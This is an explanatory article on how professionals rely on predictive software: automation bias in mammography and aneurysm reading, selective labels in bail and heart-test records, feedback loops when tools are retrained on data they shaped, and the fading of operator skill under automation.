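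With the software, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. The software may not have caused all 39 misses, because radiologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings, and no group read the mammograms twice without AI. The rise in $d'$ suggests that the advice also helped them tell women with cancer from women without it. Whoever sets the software's cut-off may therefore also be partly setting the radiologists' threshold. Among the cases that triage keeps for radiologists, the higher prevalence of cancer could lead them to recall more women, while software tuned for ordinary screening could lead them to recall fewer.

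### Wrong advice

Automation bias is more serious when a professional accepts an answer that her own examination would show to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings, after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

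| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), did much worse when the advice was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow advice that rated an image as more serious than it was. The experiment shows that wrong advice can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy, but its percentages are a poor guide to ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not always mean a missed cancer, and because the experiment compared right advice with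 wrong advice, it does not show how these radiologists would have rated the same images without AI advice.

A later experiment on brain scans did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 cases, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. This supports the finding that experience protects readers, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings. The result also concerns only false alarms, so it doesn't show whether experts would resist software that wrongly passed a scan as normal.

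Radiologists can also be more suspicious of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, after either software or another radiologist had marked the images. The odds that they overturned a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the software. They also corrected more errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading. Most of their corrections to the software were of false alarms, but they also dismissed 13 cancers that it had marked correctly. Final accuracy was still lower when the software read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms than the human first readers.

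The way the researchers introduced the software may help to explain the contrast with Dratsch and colleagues. Sossavi and colleagues gave their second readers a summary of its performance and common failures, whereas Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions in a row. One of Sossavi's co-authors works for the company that makes the software used in their study, though the result was not favourable to the product.

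Professionals can change an answer after seeing machine advice without showing automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for revising a reading after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they sometimes said the output had helped them notice something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Residents who went back and examined an overlooked finding may have used the advice well, but those who only became more confident may not have looked at the image again.

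To measure such changes, the MASAI team is running the trial's software on the control group's mammograms, whose readers never saw its scores, Lång told AuntMinnie. The researchers can then compare how radiologists with and without AI handled images of similar risk, to learn whether AI support led to fewer false alarms on low-risk images and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. This avoids the laboratory problem because all the readings come from real screening. It will be harder to tell whether the score changed what radiologists noticed or only how readily they recalled a woman. Missed cancers will also be hard to compare on low-risk images, because so few of those images show cancer.

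## Why the records miss some outcomes

Decisions about cases also determine which outcomes anyone can record. A court learns whether a defendant would turn up for trial only if a judge releases him, and a hospital learns whether a patient has a blocked artery only if a doctor orders the test. Recorded outcomes that exist only for some cases because of such decisions are called selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), studied them in records from criminal justice, health care and insurance.

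The missing outcomes do harm mainly because judges and doctors often choose whom to release or test using information that never reaches the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court or how much pain a patient seems to be in. If they chose at random, the missing outcomes would do little harm.

### The gap in symbols

Let $x$ be everything the record contains about a case. Let $Y = 1$ if the bad outcome happens, or would happen if the person were free or untreated, and let $S = 1$ if someone observes the outcome. Developers want the risk among all cases that look like $x$, but the record contains outcomes only for those with $S = 1$. The difference between the two risks is

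$$
P(Y{=}1 \mid x) - P(Y{=}1 \mid x, S{=}1) = P(S{=}0 \mid x)\,\bigl[\,P(Y{=}1 \mid x, S{=}0) - P(Y{=}1 \mid x, S{=}1)\,\bigr].
$$

The term in brackets compares unobserved cases with observed ones that have the same $x$. It is zero if the decision depended only on $x$ and chance. As *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) points out, it is generally not zero if the judge used information that is missing from $x$ and also predicts the outcome. Using missing information that is unrelated to risk would not distort the record. Collecting more cases does not remove the distortion, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

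### A thousand defendants

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 defendants look identical on paper, but half show a warning sign visible only in court. "Failure" here means missing a court date or committing a crime before trial.

| Group | Defendants | Risk of failure | Released | Failures among the released | Jailed | Failures if the jailed had gone free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 500 | 60% | 100 | 60 | 400 | 240 |
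| No warning sign | 500 | 20% | 500 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 40% | 600 | 160 | 400 | 240 |

The court's record contains 160 failures in 600 releases, or 27%. The true risk for the whole group is 40%.

Suppose developers train a tool on this record, and the court's policy is to release anyone whose risk is below 30%. The tool has no data on the warning sign, so it gives all 1,000 defendants a risk of about 27% and recommends releasing everyone. If the court follows it, 400 defendants fail, compared with the 267 forecast and the 160 who failed under the judge. An ordinary test would not have caught the problem, because developers usually test a tool on past cases kept out of training, and those cases also come from people the judge released. The tool would have predicted a risk of about 27% for that group, and about 27% of them would have failed.

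In this example the court would eventually discover the error, because it releases everyone and can observe all the outcomes. An error in the other direction could last much longer. If a tool wrongly rated the whole group at 50% and the court jailed them all, the court would never observe the outcomes that could show the rating was wrong.

### Heart patients whom doctors did not test

Selective labels can also reverse a model's ranking, so that it rates the lowest-risk patients as the highest-risk. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) report a possible case of this from an urban hospital's emergency department in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The training data came from patients who had cardiac catheterisation, a test in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's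 arteries. Each label recorded whether the patient then had a stent or bypass operation. The hospital did this test in 2,437 of the visits studied. In another 65,854, patients had neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

The models did fairly well among catheterised patients, scoring a patient who had the operation above one who did not 74% to 77% of the time. Untested patients had no such label, so the researchers checked which of them had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days. The models scored a patient who had an event above one who did not only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance.

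Schubert and colleagues explain that some heart disease does not show on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG is unlikely to have catheterisation unless something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms or a blood test result. The normal ECGs among catheterised patients therefore come mostly from people with another reason for concern. A model given only the ECG can learn to associate a normal one with disease.

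They tested this reasoning in a simulation. In one version, 70% of the disease was invisible on the ECG and doctors relied heavily on other signs when choosing whom to test. Its settings imply these shares of patients with disease:

| ECG | Tested patients | Untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Least suspicious | 75% | 14% |
| Most suspicious | 56% | 56% |

A model could be exactly right about the tested patients and still rank the untested ones in reverse order. This happened only when invisible disease and selective testing were both present.

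The researchers also trained separate models for different heart conditions on recordings from 13,589 patients in Chongqing who had all had their arteries imaged. The model for heart attacks with a blocked artery ranked the untested patients at the first hospital correctly 71% of the time. The model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, did so only 31% of the time. Of the tenth of patients the angina model scored lowest, 34.3% had a major event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

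These results fit the explanation but do not prove it. The models from the first hospital were trained to predict operations but tested on later events, so the outcome changed as well as the patients. For example, an ECG that suggests heart failure might predict death without predicting a stent. The angina result may also have a simpler cause. About 15% of the Chongqing recordings came from patients with heart attacks, and if these were used as negative examples, the angina model would have learned to give heart attacks low scores.

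A common statistical fix gives extra weight to observed cases that resemble the unobserved ones. In the simulation, weights based on the ECG alone did not prevent the reversal, but weights based on the true chance of being tested, which took into account the signs missing from the model's data, restored a useful ranking. Developers rarely have those signs, because the problem arises when they are not recorded.

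### Comparing strict and lenient judges

In courts, researchers can partly work around the missing information because judges differ in how many people they release and many courts assign cases almost at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences in a method they called contraction. They start with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are on record. From this group, they hypothetically jail the defendants the tool rates riskiest, until the number still free matches the number released by a stricter judge with a similar caseload. They then compare failures among the defendants still free with failures among those the stricter judge released.

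Suppose a second judge also sees 1,000 defendants like those in the example. She releases all 500 without the warning sign and 300 of those with it, and 280 of these 800 fail. To match the first judge's 600 releases, the tool has to jail 200 of the 800. Their records all look alike, so it can only choose at random, and about 210 of the remaining 600 fail. The first judge also released 600, and 160 of them failed. Contraction shows that the tool does worse than the first judge, which the ordinary test missed.

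Contraction can still make a tool look better than it is. The second judge had already jailed 200 people with the warning sign, so the tool chose only from people the judge had screened in person and released. If it had chosen 600 people from the full 1,000, about 240 would have failed instead of 210. Contraction also requires enough cases from lenient judges, and it cannot assess a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. If the court assigns difficult defendants to particular judges, the comparison is invalid. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and notes that earlier work of this kind evaluates models but does not train better ones.

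*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated what an algorithm could achieve in bail decisions, partly by using the near-random assignment of judges. In one policy simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

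The estimated effects are large, but they depend partly on assumptions about people whom judges jailed. A policy that cuts jailing by two-fifths has to release many of these people, and nobody observed what they would have done if released. The researchers did treat these missing outcomes with more care than an ordinary test involves. The simulation also assumes that courts follow the algorithm, but real judges may react to a risk score in other ways.

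Researchers can try to extrapolate to estimate how many people would fail if more were released than the most lenient judge releases. In the example, moving from 600 releases to 800 added 120 failures, or 60 for every 100 additional people released. Extending that trend to 1,000 releases predicts 400 failures, which is correct. The extrapolation works because both judges read the warning sign in the same way and everyone still in jail has the same risk. Now suppose the lenient judge overlooks the sign and releases 800 people at random. Of these, 320 would fail, and the same extrapolation would predict 480 failures among 1,000 instead of 400.

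*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* analyses this kind of problem. Many comparisons of judges assume "average monotonicity", meaning that the judges who would jail a given defendant are, on average, at least as strict overall as those who would release him. The assumption can fail when judges observe or interpret evidence differently. In the example of the inattentive judge, it fails for 100 defendants without the warning sign, because she jails them and the stricter judge releases them.

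### Bounds on the unseen outcomes

A court that cannot compare judges can still calculate the lowest and highest possible risk. In the original example, 400 outcomes are missing. The true risk is 160 in 1,000, or 16%, if none of those defendants would have failed, and 560 in 1,000, or 56%, if all of them would have. Calculating this range requires no assumption about how the judge made her decisions, but the range is too wide for the court to determine whether the risk is below its 30% limit.

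Narrowing the range requires assumptions. It may be reasonable to assume that the jailed defendants were at least as risky as the released ones, which raises the lower limit to 27%. If an analyst also assumes that they were at most twice as risky, the upper limit falls to 37%, and the range no longer contains the true figure of 40%. The second assumption is wrong because the jailed defendants were 2.25 times as risky, but the analyst could not have learned this from the record.

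*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes a similar trade between assumptions and precision. When judges may know more than the algorithm, it gives ranges for certain measures of performance. For exact estimates, it assumes that among people with the same record, the decision to release is unrelated to the outcome. It also assumes overlap, meaning that people with any given record have some chance of release. The example satisfies overlap but violates the first assumption. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), many existing methods assume that the record contains everything relevant to the decision.

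A court can also check how strong the hidden information would have to be to change its conclusion, using a statistical method developed in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. In the example, a tool's recommendation to release everyone would be wrong if the 400 jailed defendants had an average risk above 35%, because the overall risk would then exceed 30%. A judge who knows the court might easily believe that the jailed defendants' average risk was that high.

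### Agreement among experts

Some kinds of case never have a recorded outcome because every expert treats them the same way. If every judge jails people charged with a certain offence, there are no records of how such people behave when released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the overlap assumption, that every kind of case has some chance of being labelled, is rarely reasonable because the cases experts find easiest may be entirely absent from the labelled data.

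De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, suggest using agreement among experts as a substitute label. They studied a child-maltreatment hotline, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. Existing tools predict whether the agency will remove the child from the home. This outcome is known only for reports that are investigated, and it can miss children at risk in families that need help but not separation.

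Since the records contained only one worker's decision on each call, the researchers had to infer whether workers would agree. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions, selected the cases it predicted with high confidence, and estimated how much each worker's past decisions had contributed to each prediction. If a prediction depended on decisions by many workers, the researchers treated it as agreement and used it as the label. If it depended on only one or two, they used the observed outcome instead. The resulting model was more precise on cases that workers considered high-risk but that the removal label did not fully capture.

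The method assumes that experts who agree are right, but they may instead share a false belief or a prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone cannot show which is the case. They recommend comparing the results across demographic groups to look for warning signs, though this comparison is not conclusive.

Using agreement among experts to fill gaps in the records would not help with the 1,000 defendants either. They all look the same on paper and the judge released 60% of them, so a model of her decisions would find no group that she treated consistently. The method would then rely on the observed outcomes and give the same misleading 27%. It depends on experts responding consistently to something in the record, so it cannot account for a warning sign that nobody wrote down.

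Even when experts' votes are recorded, someone has to decide how to turn them into labels. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) compares several rules for labeling cases that a seven-judge chamber decided and a higher Grand Chamber never reviewed. Suppose four judges find a violation of rights and three do not. One rule labels the case 0.57, the share of judges who found a violation. Another labels it 1 because at least one judge found a violation, and a third labels it 0 because at least one judge did not. Each rule depends on a different assumption about which judges were right.

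### Cleared mammograms

A court usually records no outcome for a defendant it jails. But a breast-screening programme records the mammograms it clears as normal, so a cancer in one of them is mislabelled at first.

The gap also has a different cause, because judges select cases partly on hidden information, while software that clears mammograms decides which images people read by its score alone. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a decision-maker observes the outcome only when a model's score reaches a cut-off. No hidden information affects the selection, but overlap fails completely because no radiologist reads any image below the cut-off. That leaves no lenient reader to compare with and no expert opinion to use as a label. Repeatedly retraining the tool on such records can carry the gap into later versions.

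Developers can correct a wrong label only after the cancer is diagnosed, either between screens (an interval cancer) or at the next screen, and both take time. Suppose the software clears the mammograms of three women who have cancer, in a programme that screens every two years. One finds a lump after eight months, another after eighteen, and the third has no symptoms before her next mammogram (invented figures). If developers label the images after twelve months, they will have one correct label and two cancers marked as normal. After two years they could correct the second. The third will stay wrong unless the next mammogram leads to a diagnosis, and the same software may clear that one too. Even if radiologists find her cancer then, the earlier image keeps its old label until somebody checks whether the tumour was already visible.

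The Mirai simulation suggests how many cancers a one-year record could miss. The software would have cleared 223 cancers. Radiologists missed 82 of these, which came to light within a year anyway and probably would have under triage as well. Nobody knows how many of the other 141 would have caused symptoms within the year without a recall, so the record could have contained anywhere from 82 to 223 of these cancers. If the record of the kept mammograms stayed the same, the software's sensitivity would have appeared to be 74%, its true value in the simulation, with all 223 recorded, and 89% with only 82 recorded.

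An interval cancer does not prove that the software missed something, because some tumours appear after the screen and others do not show up on a mammogram at all. Schubert and colleagues give the example of invasive lobular cancer, which can be invisible on a mammogram and found through other scans or symptoms. They suggest that a model trained on biopsy-confirmed cancers could learn from a mixture of visible disease and cases that doctors found for reasons outside the image, much as in their heart study, though they did not test this on mammograms. Clearing images could make that mixture worse, because interval cancers among the cleared women would be found mainly through symptoms. To get earlier and more representative labels, a programme would need people to read a random sample of the cleared images.

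## What happens when tools learn from data they shaped

Predictive tools go out of date as patients, treatments and equipment change, so developers refit them on newer records. For example, a hospital installs a model that predicts which patients are likely to die, and staff act on its scores, perhaps by treating high-scoring patients sooner. The hospital records who died, developers refit the model on those records, and the new version influences the next set of records. The records partly reflect how staff responded to the previous version's scores, but an ordinary refit does not account for that response.

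The problem depends on how staff's actions change the records. Staff record more cases where they look harder, while successful treatment prevents the outcome the tool predicted. If staff accept a wrong prediction, the record may match it.

### Records that follow attention

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to estimate where police should patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the resulting feedback loop as an urn of coloured balls. The simplest version has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn starts with red balls for crimes already recorded in A and black balls for those in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If he finds a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour. He learns nothing about the other area that day.

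Let $b$ be B's share of the balls, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area. Then, on average,

$$
\text{B's share of new balls} = \frac{\lambda_B\, b}{\lambda_A (1-b) + \lambda_B\, b}.
$$

If the two areas have the same crime rate, this equals $b$, so the urn has no tendency to move towards an even split. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to end up with any share of black balls from 0 to 100%.

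If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% in A and 11% in B. When patrols are evenly split, B gets 52.4% of the new balls, which is its true share of the crime. Adding those balls sends the officer to B more often, and once B has 60% of the balls, it gets 62.3% of the new ones. But the proof describes the very long run. On the urn's average path, the number of black balls, which represent B, would have to grow about 86-fold to raise B's share from 50% to 60%. With rates this close, chance and the starting records could affect patrols more than the difference in crime does for years.

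The researchers also simulated areas of Oakland, California, taking the starting balls from police records and the crime rates from estimates of drug use. Each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day, to imitate software that trains on recent data, though the researchers report similar results without removing balls. When the area with the most recorded incidents was paired with the area with the second most, it should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the simulation moved towards sending the officer there every day.

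Crimes that residents report can slow this loop, because they enter the record no matter where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports do not remove all of the bias, but in their model the reports can remove most of it. If residents report crime at the true rates and their reports count as much as the officer's discoveries, B gets 53.6% of patrols in the first example, close to the correct 52.4%. In the Oakland pair, the model's result is about 60%, compared with the correct 56.7%. Real residents, however, may report crime more readily in some areas than in others. Interval cancers play a similar role in breast screening.

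Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by having the officer draw a second ball after finding a crime and add a new ball only if the two differ in colour. Suppose he visits A on 900 of 1,000 days and B on the other 100, and finds a crime on 10% of visits to either. He finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps about 10% of A's crimes and 90% of B's, leaving nine from each. Survey statisticians get the same result by giving more weight to people they were less likely to sample. When the researchers applied the correction to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, its predictions remained noisy but varied around the true ratio.

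The correction works only if police have some chance of visiting each area and, when they visit, discover crime at its true rate. So it could not repair the records of a screening programme that clears every mammogram below a cut-off.

### Success that removes the signal

Successful treatment can cause the next version of a model to rate high-risk patients as low-risk. In a hypothetical example, a hospital sees 1,000 similar patients in each period, 40% of whom would die without extra treatment. The treatment halves their risk, and staff give it to anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. Developers refit the model after each period, using only that period's records.

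| Version of the model | Score it gives these patients | Do staff treat them? | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| Second | 20% | No | 400 |
| Third | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| Fourth | 20% | No | 400 |

Every version fits its training records perfectly. The second version fails because the 20% death rate in its records depended on treatment that patients stop getting because of its scores.

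In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue that the better a model and the treatments it prompts work, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate, and that refitting it may not be the best response. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A model warns that an infected patient's blood pressure is about to fall dangerously, staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the fall never happens. An ordinary evaluation would count the warning as a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often staff follow the model's recommendations, because if they usually do, apparent inaccuracy may be a sign of success.

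Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens over many cycles. Let $\rho$ be the score a model gives a type of patient, and let $h(\rho)$ be the patient's risk after staff have responded to that score. If developers simply refit the model on the latest outcomes, then

$$
\rho_{\text{next}} = h(\rho_{\text{current}}).
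$$

They assume that staff intervene more when the score is higher, so a higher score leads to a lower risk. Exactly one score then matches the risk that results from using it. Whether refitting reaches that score depends on how strongly staff respond. For example, suppose staff adjust treatment gradually and $h(\rho) = 0.40 - 0.5\rho$. Starting from 40%, successive versions give scores of 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, eventually settling at 26.7%. Liley and colleagues proved that if, near this balancing point, each extra percentage point in the score lowers the later risk by a point or more, the scores do not settle unless they start there. The scores then end up alternating between two values. The cut-off in the table is an extreme case, because a small change in the score switches treatment on or off.

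Patients may not benefit even when the scores settle. With the score settled at 26.7%, about 267 of every 1,000 patients die. If the hospital had kept the first version and had been able to keep treating patients as intensively as it would for a 40% risk, only 200 would die. More data would not solve the problem, because these calculations already assume that each version fits the latest records perfectly. Liley and colleagues also show that a better fitting method can produce a model that appears to perform worse than its predecessor, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

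The same process can distort what a model learns about causes of risk. Liley and colleagues describe a model that identifies a drug as raising the risk of emergency admission. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of those patients need emergency care. A new model fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes then underestimates the drug's danger.

Their analysis is a mathematical model, not a study of hospitals. It assumes that each period begins with new patients and that developers ignore older records, which might have revealed the swings. Even with older records, developers would have to separate the effects of the score from ordinary changes in the data over time.

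### Errors that staff turn into labels

Clinicians can also make a tool's mistakes appear correct. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. If the doctor trusts the prediction and offers palliative care instead of treatment, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction will then look correct in the record.

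Researchers simulated this feedback using the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom had died. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived and the simulated clinician trusted the prediction, the researchers changed that patient's label to "died". They then updated the model and tested it on other patients, whose labels they had not changed.

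The model began with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that it predicted death for one in five survivors. When clinicians trusted it completely, the rate kept rising as the updates continued. In one test, the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, barely changed even as the model predicted death for more and more survivors. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem.

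A rough calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients would die without the tool. The model wrongly flags 1,800 of the 9,000 survivors, and all of them enter the records as deaths. After each update, Adam and colleagues reset the model's cut-off to bring the false positive rate back to 20%, but they measured that rate with labels that the model's errors had partly corrupted. In this example, 7,200 patients still count as survivors, so the new cut-off flags 20% of them, or 1,440. If the new model ranks patients in the same order, it flags people like those 1,440 as well as people like the first 1,800. Its actual false positive rate is then 36%, rising to 49% after another round. In the simulation, leaving the cut-off fixed made the growth in false positives worse.

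Older records slow the process because their labels are correct. If developers add 10,000 earlier patients to the calculation, the rate after one update rises to 28% instead of 36%. In the simulation, false positives likewise grew fastest with a form of online updating that made one small adjustment to the model using only the newest batch of patients. They grew most slowly when the update included the original training data, whether the researchers refitted the model fully or made one small adjustment. The main danger was therefore leaving out older records. Refitting on the past year alone was also among the worst methods. Earlier research on intensive-care records had favoured this method because it adapts quickly when a hospital changes its record system, but that research did not include feedback.

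Clinicians' scepticism also limited the damage. In the rough calculation, clinicians who accepted only half of the false alarms would keep the rate to 28% after one update, even without older records. In the simulation, false positives rose more slowly when clinicians trusted the model less, and the clinicians' own false positive rate made little difference. The researchers also tried making trust fall as the model's false positive rate rose on the original training patients. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose false positive rate on those patients fell even as it learned from corrupted labels, so the simulated clinicians kept trusting it. Real clinicians who judge a tool by its record on old cases could make the same mistake.

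Adam and colleagues also tried removing suspect cases before each update. Discarding every case the model had flagged came closest to the ideal of removing only the wrong labels. It also discards records of real deaths, and it improved the ranking in these data even without feedback, so it may not work as well elsewhere.

The researchers call their study a worst-case analysis. Few clinicians would follow every prediction, and palliative care would not kill every patient who might have survived. In practice, the size of the effect depends on how often professionals accept wrong advice and whether anything later corrects the label. Professionals often accepted wrong advice in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with mammograms. In breast screening, missed cancers are more likely than false alarms to keep a wrong label. However, Adam and colleagues left out missed cases because they assumed that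 patients whom the model wrongly expected to survive would die whatever their doctors did.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put these problems into a common framework. They call a prediction "performative" if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Let $\theta$ be a model's settings and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of the data that appear when people use it. In ordinary machine learning, $D$ stays the same whichever model is in use. Here, each round of retraining finds the settings with the lowest average error $\ell$ on data that the previous model helped to produce:

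$$
\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta).
$$

A model is performatively stable if this process gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Let $\varepsilon$ limit how far the data can move when the settings move by one unit. Let $\beta$ limit how fast the slope of the error can change, and let $\gamma$ be the least amount by which the error curves upwards around its minimum. The distance from the stable model then shrinks in each round:

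$$
\lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta_{\text{stable}} \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\; \lVert \theta_t - \theta_{\text{stable}} \rVert ,
$$

so retraining converges if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is less than 1. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The hospital with a 30% cut-off violates the first one, because a change in score from 31% to 29% takes treatment away from everyone in the group.

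Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) measures changes in a model's predictions instead of its internal settings, which makes the theory easier to apply to neural networks. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses stable mixtures, in which an institution picks at random from several models. Such mixtures can exist however sharply the data respond. Hospitals may find random selection hard to accept, since Adam and colleagues expect clinicians to distrust a tool that treats similar patients differently. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites studies in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised models trained on their own output, much as the older records did in Adam and colleagues' simulation.

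Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model produces the same data no matter when someone deploys it. That would not be true if professionals lost skill while using a tool, because their later labels would differ even if the tool stayed the same.

### Why a stable model can be a bad one

A stable model makes the best predictions for the conditions its own use helps create, but it does not necessarily improve those conditions. In an invented example, a lender charges more interest to people it expects to default, and the higher payments make default more likely. One group has a 60% risk of default at the normal interest rate, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 percentage points to that risk. The first model predicts 60%, but 62% default. Retraining raises the prediction until it settles at 62.5%, which exactly matches the group's default rate, but the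 higher interest has left these borrowers worse off.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from performative optimality, which means having the lowest possible error once the model's own effects are included. In this example, the optimal model by squared error predicts a 66.7% default rate, and 63.3% of the group default. It overstates the risk but has a lower average error than the stable model, because pushing more people into default makes the outcomes easier to predict. Neither stability nor performative optimality measures whether the borrowers benefit.

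Doctors could cause similar harm by withholding treatment from patients with a poor outlook. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre uses a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours, which carry a worse outlook, respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withholds radiotherapy from patients who would have benefited from it.

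| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival with radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Six-month survival without it | 60% | 25% |

The centre used to treat everyone, so the model predicts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second. If the centre now treats only patients with a predicted survival chance of at least 50%, survival among those with fast-growing tumours falls to 25%, which means 150 more deaths within six months for every 1,000 of them. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68, because the difference in survival between the groups has grown.

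A calibration check would show that something had changed. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive, but here only 25% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no treatment that mattered, so it was useless for treatment decisions. Refitting the model in this example would remove the warning. The new model would predict 25%, match the records exactly, and still recommend no radiotherapy for these patients.

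Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example from intensive care in which retraining makes a model's predictions worse. A hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and more of them die. When developers retrain the model on these deaths, it predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital's records could not show this because none of them received it.

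Van Amsterdam and colleagues used theory and computer experiments, not patient data. Their proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Within those limits, they found harmful self-fulfilling predictions even with ordinary treatment effects. They also found the reverse, where a model helps patients but its AUC falls. This can happen when a hospital that treated no one starts treating high-risk patients, because those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's.

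Data from hospitals can therefore be hard to interpret. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that their work might, for example, change how researchers interpret an external evaluation of a widely used sepsis model. Such a model may rank patients poorly because it does not suit a new hospital, or because staff responded to its warnings and prevented some of the outcomes it predicted. To tell which, researchers would need to know what staff did after each warning and how similar patients fared when staff received none.

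## How skill fades without practice, and what happened to pilots

Triage may also change the people who use the tool, because it takes away some of the cases they practise on. Psychologists worried about this loss of practice long before AI triage, mostly in industrial plants and aircraft. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator watches it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to check that the system is working and take over when it is not.

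Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer uses. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Control skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when he takes over. He is also likely to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, which requires more skill than average.

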